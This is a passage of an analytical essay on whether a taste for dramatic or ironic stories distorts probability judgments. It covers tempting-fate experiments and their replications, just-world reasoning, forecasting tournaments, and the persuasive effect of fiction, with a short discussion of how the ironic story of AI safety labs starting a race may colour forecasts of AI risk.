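To check the middle step, Risen and Gilovich timed 211 students as they judged whether a story's ending fitted its beginning. Students took about 2.7 seconds to accept Jon's rejection if he had worn the shirt and 3.2 seconds if he hadn't. Another experiment was about a woman who did or didn't take an umbrella when rain was forecast. Students rated rain as likelier if she left it at home (6.96) than if she took it (6.15). The gap disappeared (7.11 to 7.16) among students who had first seen a reference to rain, flashed too briefly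 to notice. It should disappear if the explanation is right, because leaving an umbrella at home can't bring rain to mind if it is there already.

These results are weaker than they look. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 68)* reviews the original statistics and finds that three separate tests of whether speed accounted for the ratings had p-values of 0.05, 0.057 and 0.06. A p-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect. Three results so close to the usual 0.05 cutoff are unlikely to occur by luck, and the review suggests selective analysis as the explanation. It expresses less doubt about the basic effect on ratings, which appeared throughout the original experiments.

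In the last experiment, some of the 122 students counted backward by threes from 564 while they read the classroom story. Their average rating was 5.27 when the student in the story hadn't done the assigned reading and 2.70 when the student had. Among students who weren't counting, the averages were 2.93 and 1.90. Risen and Gilovich took this to mean that the belief in tempting fate comes from intuition, which people normally correct if they have the attention to spare. Hutson describes another of their results that is consistent with this. When asked to answer rationally, 90% of people denied that swapping away a lottery ticket makes it more likely to win, but when asked for their gut feeling, 46% said that it does. Someone who writes down a considered probability is presumably closer to answering rationally than to giving a gut feeling, so she may feel that an ironic outcome is more likely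 without letting that change her number.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Researchers at Tilburg University published a successful replication in 2013. They asked 133 students to imagine being in a discussion group of about twenty people, where the teacher would call on someone to summarize an article, and to rate how likely they were to be called on. Students who imagined skipping the homework gave an average rating of 6.19, compared with 5.24 both for those who imagined doing it and for those who imagined preparing especially well. In a second experiment with 271 students, the average was 5.04 for those who imagined skipping the homework and 4.71 for those whose story didn't mention preparation, a smaller difference that chance could easily produce. The effect seemed to occur only among women, but the researchers hadn't predicted this and weren't sure what to make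 of it.

The Dutch ratings also show that these scales are a poor measure of probability. With twenty students in the room, each has roughly a 5% chance of being picked by the teacher, yet every group's average rating was near the middle of a ten-point scale. A one-point gap on such a scale can't be converted into percentage points.

The Tilburg team had first looked for the opposite effect, in which precautions make misfortune seem less likely. An Israeli experiment had found that people reminded of their health insurance thought they were less likely to need medical care. Three attempts to reproduce this result failed, the largest with 403 Americans. People may more readily believe that carelessness brings on trouble than that prudence prevents it.

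The first prominent failure to replicate the tempting-fate effect came from a project that repeated about a hundred psychology experiments and published its results in 2015. The project ran the counting experiment on 226 online workers and found that the unread assignment had no effect, whether or not participants were counting. Risen and Gilovich had warned beforehand that online workers might already be distracted and might not care much about classrooms.

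*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a far larger test, supported Risen and Gilovich's finding. It gave the classroom story to 8,000 people, whose ratings averaged 4.58 in the version where the reading was skipped and 4.14 in the version where it was done. The effect size, d, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. It was 0.18, against 0.39 in the original experiment. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one given the skipped-reading version will give the higher rating about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by pure chance. The effect was slightly larger (0.22) among the 4,599 undergraduates, the group Risen and Gilovich considered the fairest test. Its size differed very little between men and women, so the Dutch result for women was probably mostly noise.

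The counting effect has replicated much less well. In *Many Labs 5*, Mathur, Bart-Plange and colleagues (2020) developed a new procedure with Risen and Gilovich and ran it at four universities that resembled the original site. With 754 people, they found neither the basic effect nor any sign that counting magnified it. Six less similar universities produced comparable results. In a summary of the wider project, Ebersole and colleagues (2020) report the counting effect as a correlation of 0.19 in the original experiment, −0.01 at the four universities and −0.04 in a new sample of 2,811 online workers.

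The basic effect appeared among 8,000 people but not among 754. If its true size is 0.18, an experiment with 754 people would miss it about three times in ten by the usual standard of significance, so one miss is not very surprising. Mathur and colleagues also report that results from the big online sample didn't differ meaningfully from those at the universities, which is harder to explain. The classroom story may produce the effect in some groups and not others, or Klein and colleagues' result may depend on something peculiar to their procedure.

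FORRT's *Why people are reluctant to tempt fate*, an online catalogue of replications, lists three failures and one mixed result for the experiment. The third failure comes from a 2023 collection of student replication projects. This count understates the evidence for the basic effect. It omits the Dutch experiments, lists the 8,000-person result as "mixed" although it went in the predicted direction, and gives it no more weight than the test with 226 people. Given all the evidence, it is most likely that tempting fate has a small effect on people's ratings and that distracting them does not make it larger.

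### Feeling responsible for the bad luck

Risen and Gilovich's explanation depends on how bad the outcome would feel. Swirsky, Fernbach and Sloman (2011), in *An illusion of control modulates the reluctance to tempt fate*, instead propose that people feel, at some level, that the presumptuous act causes the misfortune. Causes come before their effects, so on this account an act should seem to tempt fate only while the outcome is still undecided. Opening a rejection letter while wearing a Stanford shirt would be equally embarrassing whether or not the committee had already decided when you put the shirt on.

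In one of their stories, a job applicant signs a contract for a house near the firm before learning whether she has the job. The contract is either binding, which would make a rejection much worse, or easy to get out of. The firm has either made its decision already or will make it later. Swirsky and colleagues varied the T-shirt and classroom stories in similar ways. These are the average ratings, out of 10, of how likely the bad outcome was:

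| Story | Undecided: tempted fate | Undecided: didn't | Decided but unknown: tempted fate | Decided but unknown: didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding house contract | 7.43 | 4.95 | 4.18 | 5.33 |
| Non-binding contract | 6.35 | 5.40 | 6.85 | 5.55 |
| Stanford shirt at a party where everyone knows | 7.65 | 4.50 | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| Stanford shirt, no party | 6.10 | 4.85 | 6.85 | 5.20 |
| Skipped the reading to go drinking | 6.11 | 3.79 | 4.35 | 3.86 |
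| Skipped the reading to write a paper due the next day | 3.78 | 3.58 | 3.33 | 3.00 |

When the act raised the stakes, as with the binding contract and the party, the effect was large while the outcome was still open. It vanished or reversed once someone had decided the outcome. This is hard to explain by how much a bad outcome would hurt alone. Choosing to write a paper hardly seemed to tempt fate, perhaps because the student was in trouble whatever she did.

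But the illusion of control doesn't explain everything either. Wearing the shirt with no party to go to raised the ratings by more than a point, even when the letter was already in the mailbox. Swirsky and colleagues hadn't predicted this and suggest that the feeling may arise in two separate ways. Most of their groups had only 20 to 30 people, so the exact sizes of these gaps aren't reliable. The pattern for the binding contract did hold up in a follow-up with 40 people, who gave 6.2 if the firm had yet to decide and 3.4 if it already had.

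People who feel that one gesture can bring on bad luck may also feel that another can send it away. Hutson describes an Israeli study in which half the participants knocked on wood at least once after questions such as whether a close relative had had lung cancer. *Reversing One's Fortune by Pushing Away Bad Luck* (Zhang, Risen and Hosey, 2014) proposes that such rituals make misfortune seem less likely because they involve a movement away from the body, and tests this with ordinary throwing as well as knocking. The eight studies in *Anthropomorphism of God Elicits Beliefs in Tempting Fate* (2022) link belief in tempting fate to imagining God with a human-like mind. People who imagine such a God may see an ironic ending as a deserved punishment.

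### Getting what one deserves

Just-world belief is the view that people tend to get what they deserve. *Maternal belief in a just world and moral commentary* (2026) distinguishes two forms of it. People who believe in immanent justice attribute a present misfortune to past wrongdoing, while people who believe in ultimate justice expect future good fortune to make up for an undeserved loss. Stories often show both kinds of justice, as when a villain falls off a cliff or an orphan inherits an estate.

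The evidence for immanent justice reasoning is fairly broad. Callan, Ellard and Nicol (2006), in *The belief in a just world and immanent justice reasoning in adults*, told participants about a person who behaved well or badly and then had an unrelated car accident or lottery win. Participants were most inclined to see the event as a result of the earlier behavior when the two matched, as when a good person won the lottery. Callan, Sutton and Dovale (2010), in *When deserving translates into causing*, found that people make such connections more strongly while busy with another task. Given what happened to the counting effect in the tempting fate experiments, that result needs large replications before anyone relies on it. Callan, Harvey and colleagues (2013), in *Through the looking glass*, found that thinking about long-term goals also strengthens the tendency.

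Adults also reason this way, sometimes more than children do. The review *Immanent justice reasoning* (2014) sets out the conditions under which adults do so, and explains that early researchers thought only children did. Science News' *Older isn't wiser in moral reasoning* reports an experiment in which Lakshmi Raman and Gerald Winer gave sixth-graders and college students in India and the United States stories about a robber who catches a mysterious deadly disease. The college students were more inclined than the sixth-graders to see the disease as punishment, contrary to the standard theory of moral development.

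None of this shows that people *predict* deserved endings. These studies asked what caused an event that had already happened, and a strong belief about causes can imply only a small change in a forecast. Suppose an ordinary man has a 1% chance of a serious car accident this year. After a thief has one, an observer says there is a 10% chance that his thefts somehow caused it. To be consistent, she only has to believe that thieves have a 1.11% chance of an accident, because the extra 0.11 points are a tenth of that total. An effect that would be obvious in an experiment on blame might move a forecast by a tenth of a percentage point.

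Fewer studies test predictions about the future. *Why and when suffering increases the perceived likelihood of fortuitous rewards* reports that people judge a stroke of luck more likely for someone who has suffered. One explanation it discusses is that undeserved suffering threatens people's belief in a just world, and expecting a reward restores it. Similarly, Anderson and colleagues found that participants whose just-world belief had been threatened expected a teenager to have a more enjoyable and meaningful future if he had been badly injured than if he had been mildly injured.

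There is less evidence that people forecast bad ends for bad people. *How strongly do moral character inferences predict forecasts of the future?* describes ample evidence that beliefs about justice affect how people explain misfortunes, but treats their effect on forecasts as not yet established. Such forecasts can also be reasonable. As *Getting “Just Deserts” or Seeing the “Silver Lining”* points out, good people may have better lives for ordinary reasons, for example because helping others improves their own well-being. Similarly, a man who cheats his business partners will probably struggle to find new ones, and people can predict this without believing that the world is just.

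### Twists and climaxes

A dramatic ending might be a sudden reversal or a crisis that everything has been building towards, and it needn't be ironic or deserved. Direct evidence that people overestimate the chance of such endings is much harder to find than evidence about tempting fate. Political experts in forecasting tournaments have predicted more change than occurred, but most changes aren't dramatic endings.

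The closest laboratory result may be the gambler's fallacy, the false belief that a random event becomes less likely because it has happened recently. *Replication Report*, by van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues, re-examines a 2025 paper by Xiang, Dorst and Gershman, who ran five experiments in which 150 people each watched 18 sequences of colored balls. People showed the fallacy strongly when they had to make a single definite prediction. They expected a streak to end, much as readers expect a hero's good luck to run out. But this may not reflect a taste for drama, because colored balls aren't dramatic and a mistaken belief that random sequences even out would produce the same error.

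Outside the laboratory, expecting a streak to end is often correct. Hutson gives the example of a baseball pitcher who has not yet allowed a hit. His teammates avoid mentioning it for fear of jinxing him. Nearly every such streak ends before the game does, whether or not anyone mentions it, but anyone who did gets the blame. An experiment on drama would have to separate a taste for dramatic endings from a correct expectation that they will happen. Researchers could ask fans how often matches are decided in the final minute and compare their answers with the records. Even then, an overestimate might only show that people remember exciting matches better than dull ones.

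### The people who set out to make AI safe

Discussions of AI often include an ironic plot in which people who fear that AI will be dangerous start a company to build it safely, the company sets off a race, and the race produces the disaster they feared. Some facts fit this plot. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders wanted advanced AI to benefit humanity. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and made safety its stated purpose. Both companies now build some of the most capable models in the world, and critics accuse both of speeding up the race.

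This plot has nearly every feature that the experiments suggest makes a bad outcome feel likely. The disaster would feel worse because the founders caused it, the outcome is still undecided, and a reader who thinks the founders arrogant may feel that they deserve it. But belief in a just world could also make a catastrophe feel less likely, since the billions of bystanders it would kill have done nothing to deserve it.

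People who dismiss the danger also tell stories with ironic endings. In one, investors boast that AI will transform everything, then lose their money when the boom collapses. In another, people who warn of a catastrophe spend their careers preparing for it, and it never arrives. A reader who enjoys seeing the proud humbled can find support for either side.

None of the experiments described here tested forecasts about AI, so we can only guess how far their results carry over. Even if the effect in Many Labs 2 carried over in full, it would be modest. If P(doom) values in a group typically vary by 20 percentage points around their average, the effect would shift them by 0.18 × 20, or 3.6 points. That could matter to someone deciding between 5% and 10%, but it can't explain why one expert gives a probability below 0.01% and another gives one above 95%.

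Ordinary competition could also make the ironic plot come true. Suppose the leading AI company, left to itself, has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A more careful group founds a rival that has an even chance of getting to advanced AI first. If the rival does get there first, the chance of disaster is only 5%. But the older company responds by cutting its safety testing, which raises its own risk to 18%. The overall risk is now 11.5%, the average of 5% and 18%. The careful group has made a disaster more likely, even though each of its members may have acted sensibly given what the others were doing.

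If competition raises the older company's risk only to 13%, the overall risk falls to 9%, so founding the rival was a good idea and the irony disappears. To choose between these cases, a forecaster would need to know how much companies cut their testing when a competitor catches up, not how neatly the disaster would punish the people who caused it.

People can also easily confuse the chance that a disaster would be ironic with the chance that it will happen. Suppose four in five leading AI companies have founders who set out to make AI safe, and all the companies are equally likely to cause a disaster. If one of them causes a disaster, there is an 80% chance that it will be ironic, whether the chance of a disaster was 1% or 50%. The founders' intentions should change the estimated chance of a disaster only if they affect what the companies do, such as how long they test a model before releasing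 it.

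## What do forecasting tournaments show about thinking in stories?

Experiments like those on Linda and on tempting fate show that a story-like feature can shift people's judgments, but they rarely show how much it reduces their accuracy. Forecasting tournaments come closer to measuring this. The organizers ask many people to estimate the probabilities of the same events, then score the estimates once the outcomes are known. With enough forecasts, they can compare the accuracy of people who reason in different ways.

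### Hedgehogs and foxes

Philip Tetlock began collecting political forecasts from experts in the 1980s and published the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes the project, which ran for almost 20 years. The experts, who typically had doctorates, averaged 12 years of experience. For each question they divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding steady or gaining strength at the next election. Tetlock compared their scores with those of an imaginary chimp that gave each outcome a third of the points.

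The experts barely beat the chimp and did worse than simple formulas that projected the recent past into the future, but they did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. People sometimes summarize these results as showing that experts are no better than chimps, a claim Tetlock rejects. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers keen to expose false expertise exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

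Thinking style affected accuracy more than experience or working within one's own field, both of which made little difference. Borrowing from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock described some experts as "hedgehogs", who extend one big idea to every subject, and others as "foxes", who combine many small ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better calibrated and better at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. When events surprised them, foxes adjusted their beliefs by 59% of the amount that Bayes's rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

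A big idea can work like a plot. Someone who believes that overextended empires always collapse will expect every border crisis to end that way. But Tetlock measured thinking style, not a taste for stories, and hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, might forecast badly simply because they are stubborn.

He also found that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes' forecasts. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that everybody shares. The hedgehogs' extra mistakes were therefore probably due mainly to their attachment to different theories, rather than to a shared taste for dramatic endings.

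The public may hear more from hedgehogs than from foxes. In a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte notes that experts who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident, and that journalists favored decisive, flamboyant hedgehogs over foxes who hedged.

### Imagining the end of Canada

Some consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. Their clients imagine several detailed futures, including ones they would normally dismiss. Tetlock tried this with his experts on two subjects, the possible breakup of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. The Canadian exercise took place around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. The experts gave probabilities for many combinations of separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of ill feeling, instead of a single probability that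 Quebec would leave.

Outcomes seemed more likely once the experts had imagined them. Before the Canadian exercise, their probabilities for the country's possible futures added up to 100%, as they should. Afterwards the totals averaged 158%, and 209% among foxes. Econlib (2006) reports that foxes who specialized in the subject made the worst errors, while hedgehogs benefited from their habit of dismissing odd hypotheticals. Tetlock argues that people find it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind because "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible".

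Scenario exercises often finish by asking people to adjust their numbers until they add up to 100%, but this doesn't remove the bias the scenarios introduce. Suppose a fox starts by giving 80% to a united Canada and 20% to a breakup. She then imagines five ways the country could split and gives each one 15%, while her estimate for unity rises to 83%. Her total is now 158%. Scaling everything down to 100% leaves her with a 47% chance of a breakup, more than double her original figure, although she has no new evidence about Canada. Hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates when they saw that their numbers didn't add up to 100%. Foxes moved towards the new ones, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

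That loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the sums. Quebec rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so a slightly different vote could have made the foxes' inflated estimates look accurate. But estimates totaling 209% would have been a mistake whatever the result.

Much of this is the unpacking effect that Redelmeier and colleagues found among doctors. Two results in LeCompte's review suggest that stories made it worse. Probabilities rose more when a scenario described change than when it described the status quo, and the effect grew as scenarios became more detailed. But the result about change can be explained without stories. Someone who gives a united Canada an 80% chance can raise that by at most 20 points, while someone who gives a breakup a 20% chance can raise it by up to 80.

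These exercises may still be useful to people who don't need a probability. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, defends them as a way of getting experts and decision makers to think together about things they would otherwise ignore.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament between five teams. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about events between a month and a year away, and the organizers picked questions where a reasonable forecast would be a probability between 10% and 90%. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013.

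The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups, with or without training. Each year it put the most accurate people, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* reports that about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next. Only about 2% of forecasters earned the title, so if the rankings had been pure luck, hardly anyone would have kept it. Some of that consistency probably came from working with other superforecasters rather than from individual talent.

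Superforecasters were broadly foxes, as one might expect from *Expert Political Judgment*. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analyzes more than 150,000 forecasts made by 743 people over two years. The more accurate forecasters scored higher on intelligence tests, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They also spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often.

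Small differences between their probabilities affected accuracy. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 of the project's forecasts to match the vaguer expressions that intelligence analysts use, such as "likely". The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. A story that shifts a good forecaster's estimate by a few points can therefore make it meaningfully less accurate.

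In its first year, the project came close to testing storytelling directly by randomly assigning some people to training in probability and others to training in scenarios. But Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that the scenario training taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, question their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases. This guards against the error that the Canadian exercise produced, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of thinking in stories.

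### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasters in these tournaments also wrote down their reasons. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) suspected that people forecast better if they use reference classes and resist "neat narratives about the inevitability of outcomes". Forecasters in a 2019 tournament predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between June 20 and September 30. One wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored, and another wrote that the last such launch had been in 2017.

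The remark about Kim's personality is an example of the inside view, while the date of the last launch could be the start of a base rate. North Korea tested a medium-range missile on October 2, two days after the period ended. The remark about Kim may have been perceptive, but nobody could have used it to tell whether he would act by the end of September.

Karvetski and colleagues used software to score tens of thousands of these explanations. One score estimated how likely it was that the writer had compared the case with similar ones. Another measured "dialectical complexity", which is how far the writer weighed conflicting considerations (more "howevers") instead of piling up reasons on one side (more "moreovers"). These are the correlations with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

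| Feature of the written reasons | 485 forecasters in 2019 | Good Judgment Project, 1,948 yearly records |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the case with similar ones | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighing conflicting considerations | 0.20 | 0.28 |

These relationships are real but modest. A correlation of 0.32 means that the use of reference classes accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy, and a correlation of 0.18 means about 3%. More accurate forecasters also wrote longer explanations, which score higher on both measures, but both measures predicted accuracy better than length did.

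The Good Judgment Project figures may also overstate how useful the habit is. They combine trained people with untrained ones and superforecasters with everyone else. The training taught people to look for reference classes but also improved accuracy in other ways, so trained people would tend to have both the habit and better scores even if the habit itself helped little. The 2019 sample didn't include these experimental groups, which may be why its correlation is smaller.

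Karvetski and colleagues did not measure how story-like an explanation was. Their closest measure was the use of words about the future, such as "will" and "soon". In 2019 its correlation with accuracy was −0.09, compared with 0.13 for words about the past. This is very slight evidence against storytelling, because forecasts that tell no story, such as "inflation will stay near its average", also use the future tense. The result for weighing both sides is more relevant, because an explanation in which every fact leads to the same ending would score badly on that measure. People who wrote that way tended to be less accurate.

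### A bias towards yes

People may overestimate the chance of a dramatic event just because someone has asked about it. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. For each of 30 to 40 statements, the officials estimated the chance that it was true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

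The error was larger for statements they believed (33 points) than for statements they doubted (22 points). To test whether the wording caused this, Friedman randomly gave each person one of two opposite versions of the same statement. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The averages for each pair should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%, an excess of about five points for each version.

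The medical students whom Redelmeier and colleagues asked about a patient's survival didn't show this bias. But Friedman's sample is much larger and covers many more subjects, and the totals exceeded 100% for 244 of his 280 questions. His officials answered quickly, though, and would presumably take more care over a real decision. Two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence improved their scores.

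Most of the statements concerned undramatic present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, which fits Koehler's idea that considering a hypothesis means temporarily assuming it. The 2,546 answers that were forecasts showed the same bias, apparently more strongly. Even people with no taste for disaster stories might therefore give too high a probability when asked "Will an AI system cause a major disaster by 2030?", and they might also do so when asked "Will the decade pass without a major AI disaster?"

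### Change, deadlines and markets

Tetlock's experts gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and specialists did this more than people forecasting outside their fields. The format of his questions may be part of the reason. Many questions had three possible outcomes, with the status quo in the middle and a change on either side, such as growth slowing down or speeding up. Splitting change into two outcomes should raise the total probability people give it.

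Most tournament questions take the form "Will X happen by date Y?", and the answer is often "no". Forecasters expect too much drama if the events happen less often than they say. A high proportion of "no" answers doesn't show this by itself, because question writers can choose unlikely events.

Deadlines create a problem of their own. If an event has a chance f of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening within T years is

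1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If f is 10%, the chance is 2.6% over the next three months and 65% over the next ten years. People can feel that a vivid event is coming without having a sense of when. Someone who therefore says 20% in both cases will overestimate the chance for three months and underestimate it for ten years. Tetlock and colleagues find a milder version of this error. Their forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods, but most of those who started at 10% or more didn't raise them as much as the formula requires.

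People also fail to forecast dramatic events that nobody has asked about. Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) notes that *The Economist*'s annual issue of predictions for that year contained no hint of the Arab uprisings, the Japanese tsunami or its effects on nuclear power. Tournaments can't detect this kind of mistake, because someone has to think of an event before it can become a question.

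Prediction markets let researchers compare prices with outcomes. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents implies a chance of roughly 5%. If dramatic events at that price happened only 1% of the time, buyers would be overpaying for them. But the drama might not be the reason, since racetrack bettors are well known for overpaying for long shots of every kind.

A trader who recognizes the mistake may also have little reason to correct it. She has to put up 95 cents, perhaps for a year, to bet against a 5-cent contract, and she collects $1 if the event doesn't happen. If the true chance is 1%, her expected profit is 4 cents, a return of about 4%. Government bonds might pay her as much with less risk, so the price can stay at 5 cents even if no trader has a taste for stories. To show that drama matters, researchers would have to compare dramatic and dull events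 with similar prices and deadlines.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within a few years, and most of the Good Judgment Project's questions resolved within one. Forecasts about advanced AI often cover much longer periods. The best long-range comparison is a side project in which Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues scored the answers after 2022.

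Forty-two of the questions asked whether a particular country, or in some cases a terrorist group, would openly acquire nuclear weapons. One of these events happened within five years, four within ten and five within 25, so 88% of the questions resolved "no" even after 25 years. Forecasters overestimated the risk, though proliferation experts did so less than everyone else. Another 40 questions asked whether countries would break up or borders would change. Nine of these changes happened within 25 years, including the ones between Russia and Ukraine. The forecasts for these questions were too low on average at every range, but only the five-year shortfall was clearly larger than chance would produce.

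The results for borders are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to expect too much drama, because secession and war are among the most dramatic events in politics. The answer scale may have exaggerated how far the forecasts fell short. It had steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told people to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of all answers were zeros. The study had too few people and too coarse a scale to establish how people forecast change in general, but it is a good reason not to assume that they always overpredict it.

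In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat. This is the closest of his questions to those about AI catastrophe, because it concerns a disaster that has little or no precedent and appears in many films, and because part of it won't resolve until 2097. On average, proliferation experts gave an 11% chance of a nuclear attack within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. No attack happened, so the experts scored better. The two groups hardly differed on the chance of an attack within 100 years, at 40% and 42%.

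Tetlock and colleagues then calculated what the scores would have been if there had been a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007. The experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, so the others, who had worried more, would have had the better record. The same reversal could happen in tournaments about AI risk. Each year without a catastrophe improves the scores of those who doubted there would be one, and is some evidence that they were right about that year, but a single catastrophe could reverse the ranking.

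## How much do films and novels shape what people expect of AI?

Forecasting tournaments can't test Bostrom's suggestion that fiction makes some futures feel more likely, because they don't record which films people have seen. Testing it requires an experiment in which researchers give a story to some people but not others, then ask everyone what they believe about the real world. Psychologists have run many such experiments, though few of the stories involved AI.

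### A stabbing at the mall

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, gave students a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. The students then estimated how often fatal stabbings happen at malls in Ohio, with options from once every 50 years to once a week, and how often they happen in the United States. They also filled in a questionnaire about "transportation", or how absorbed they were in the story. In the largest of three experiments, with 274 students, the more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common, averaging 11.56 on the two frequency questions combined, compared with 10.78 for the less absorbed half. The gap is about 0.3 times the typical spread of individual answers.

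Some students read the story labelled as a newspaper report, some as a magazine short story and some as a doctor's dream. The label had no reliable effect on their absorption or their beliefs. Many had forgotten the label by the end, but it still made no difference in a later experiment where nearly everyone remembered it.

These three experiments only compared readers with one another, so they don't prove that absorption changed anyone's estimate. Perhaps people who already thought malls were dangerous found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs weeks earlier, and those beliefs didn't predict how absorbed the students became. But the belief changes they report from this check were about psychiatric patients and whether the world is just, not about how often stabbings happen.

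Their fourth experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. It used a story about a boy and his dog, stranded on an iceberg without food, who refuse to eat each other. Some students had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader, which made them less absorbed. They agreed less with the story's message about loyalty (4.65 on a seven-point scale) than students who read normally (4.86). Students who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50. Unfortunately, the experiment measured values, so the strongest evidence that absorption changes beliefs comes from a test in which nobody estimated a probability.

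Absorbed readers may stop checking what they read. When Green and Brock asked 69 students to circle anything in the mall story that rang false, the more absorbed half circled about four passages on average and the less absorbed half about ten. The effect could also run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing false notes will find it hard to stay absorbed.

### False facts in short stories

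People also pick up facts from fiction. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) describes experiments in which people read short stories containing information about the real world and then used it to answer general knowledge questions. They relied on the stories even when these contradicted fairly well-known facts. *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) found that it didn't help to warn readers that fiction contains errors, or to give them easier stories that left more attention free for spotting mistakes. According to *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), readers even adopted errors on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest level of confidence.

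Learning facts from fiction is usually sensible. A novelist who sends a character to the capital of Norway will nearly always send her to Oslo, and the experimenters exploited readers' trust in such details by planting errors. But readers know that novelists invent their plots, so someone who picks up a wrong capital city from a thriller won't necessarily also conclude from it that computers rebel. These results therefore support Bostrom's suggestion only indirectly.

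### How large is the effect?

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is the newest meta-analysis of stories in film, television and radio, covering 77 experimental comparisons with 24,380 people. In these experiments, a story shifted beliefs towards its message by 0.316 times the typical spread of answers, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.55. The equivalent figure for tempting fate in Many Labs 2 was 0.18. Programs made purely to entertain were about as persuasive as those that governments and charities made to persuade, so a film can influence people's views on AI policy without having a message about it.

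Other reviews report similar or smaller effects. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found a correlation of 0.17 between seeing a story and holding beliefs that fit it, or about 0.35 on the same scale. They found mixed evidence on whether it matters that a story is fictional. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a review of 25 studies of attitudes, intentions and behavior, reports an overall effect of about 0.13 on that scale and no significant effect for printed stories.

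The effect also seems to depend on the setting. Across all the outcomes that Rahmani and colleagues examined, it averaged 0.322 in laboratories but 0.112 in field experiments, where it wasn't clearly different from zero. If P(doom) values in a group typically vary by 20 percentage points, as in the earlier calculation about tempting fate, 0.322 would be a shift of about six points and 0.112 a shift of about two. However, most of these experiments concerned health or prejudice, and a lifetime of watching films may have a larger effect than a single evening.

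It is also unclear whether the story form is responsible. Someone who fears AI after watching a film might have become just as afraid after a lecture on the same subject. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference in the 14 comparisons where one group got a story and another got the same information without one, although the estimates are imprecise. Another meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, finds that statistics influence beliefs more than stories do, while stories have more influence on what people intend to do.

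### Robots on screen

Fiction portrays AI in different ways. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, argues that American films and television vary greatly in how they portray robots and killing, and asks why the robot uprising has become the standard image in politics. An interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* names the Pinocchio story as one of Hollywood's two main plots about AI, citing the android Commander Data of *Star Trek*. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, mentions older tales such as King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which someone gets exactly what he asked for and regrets it.

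A film can make people more comfortable with machines. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues, people watched either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or an unrelated film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward, which was indirectly linked to greater openness to them. The experiment measured attitudes to robots, not how likely people thought a disaster was.

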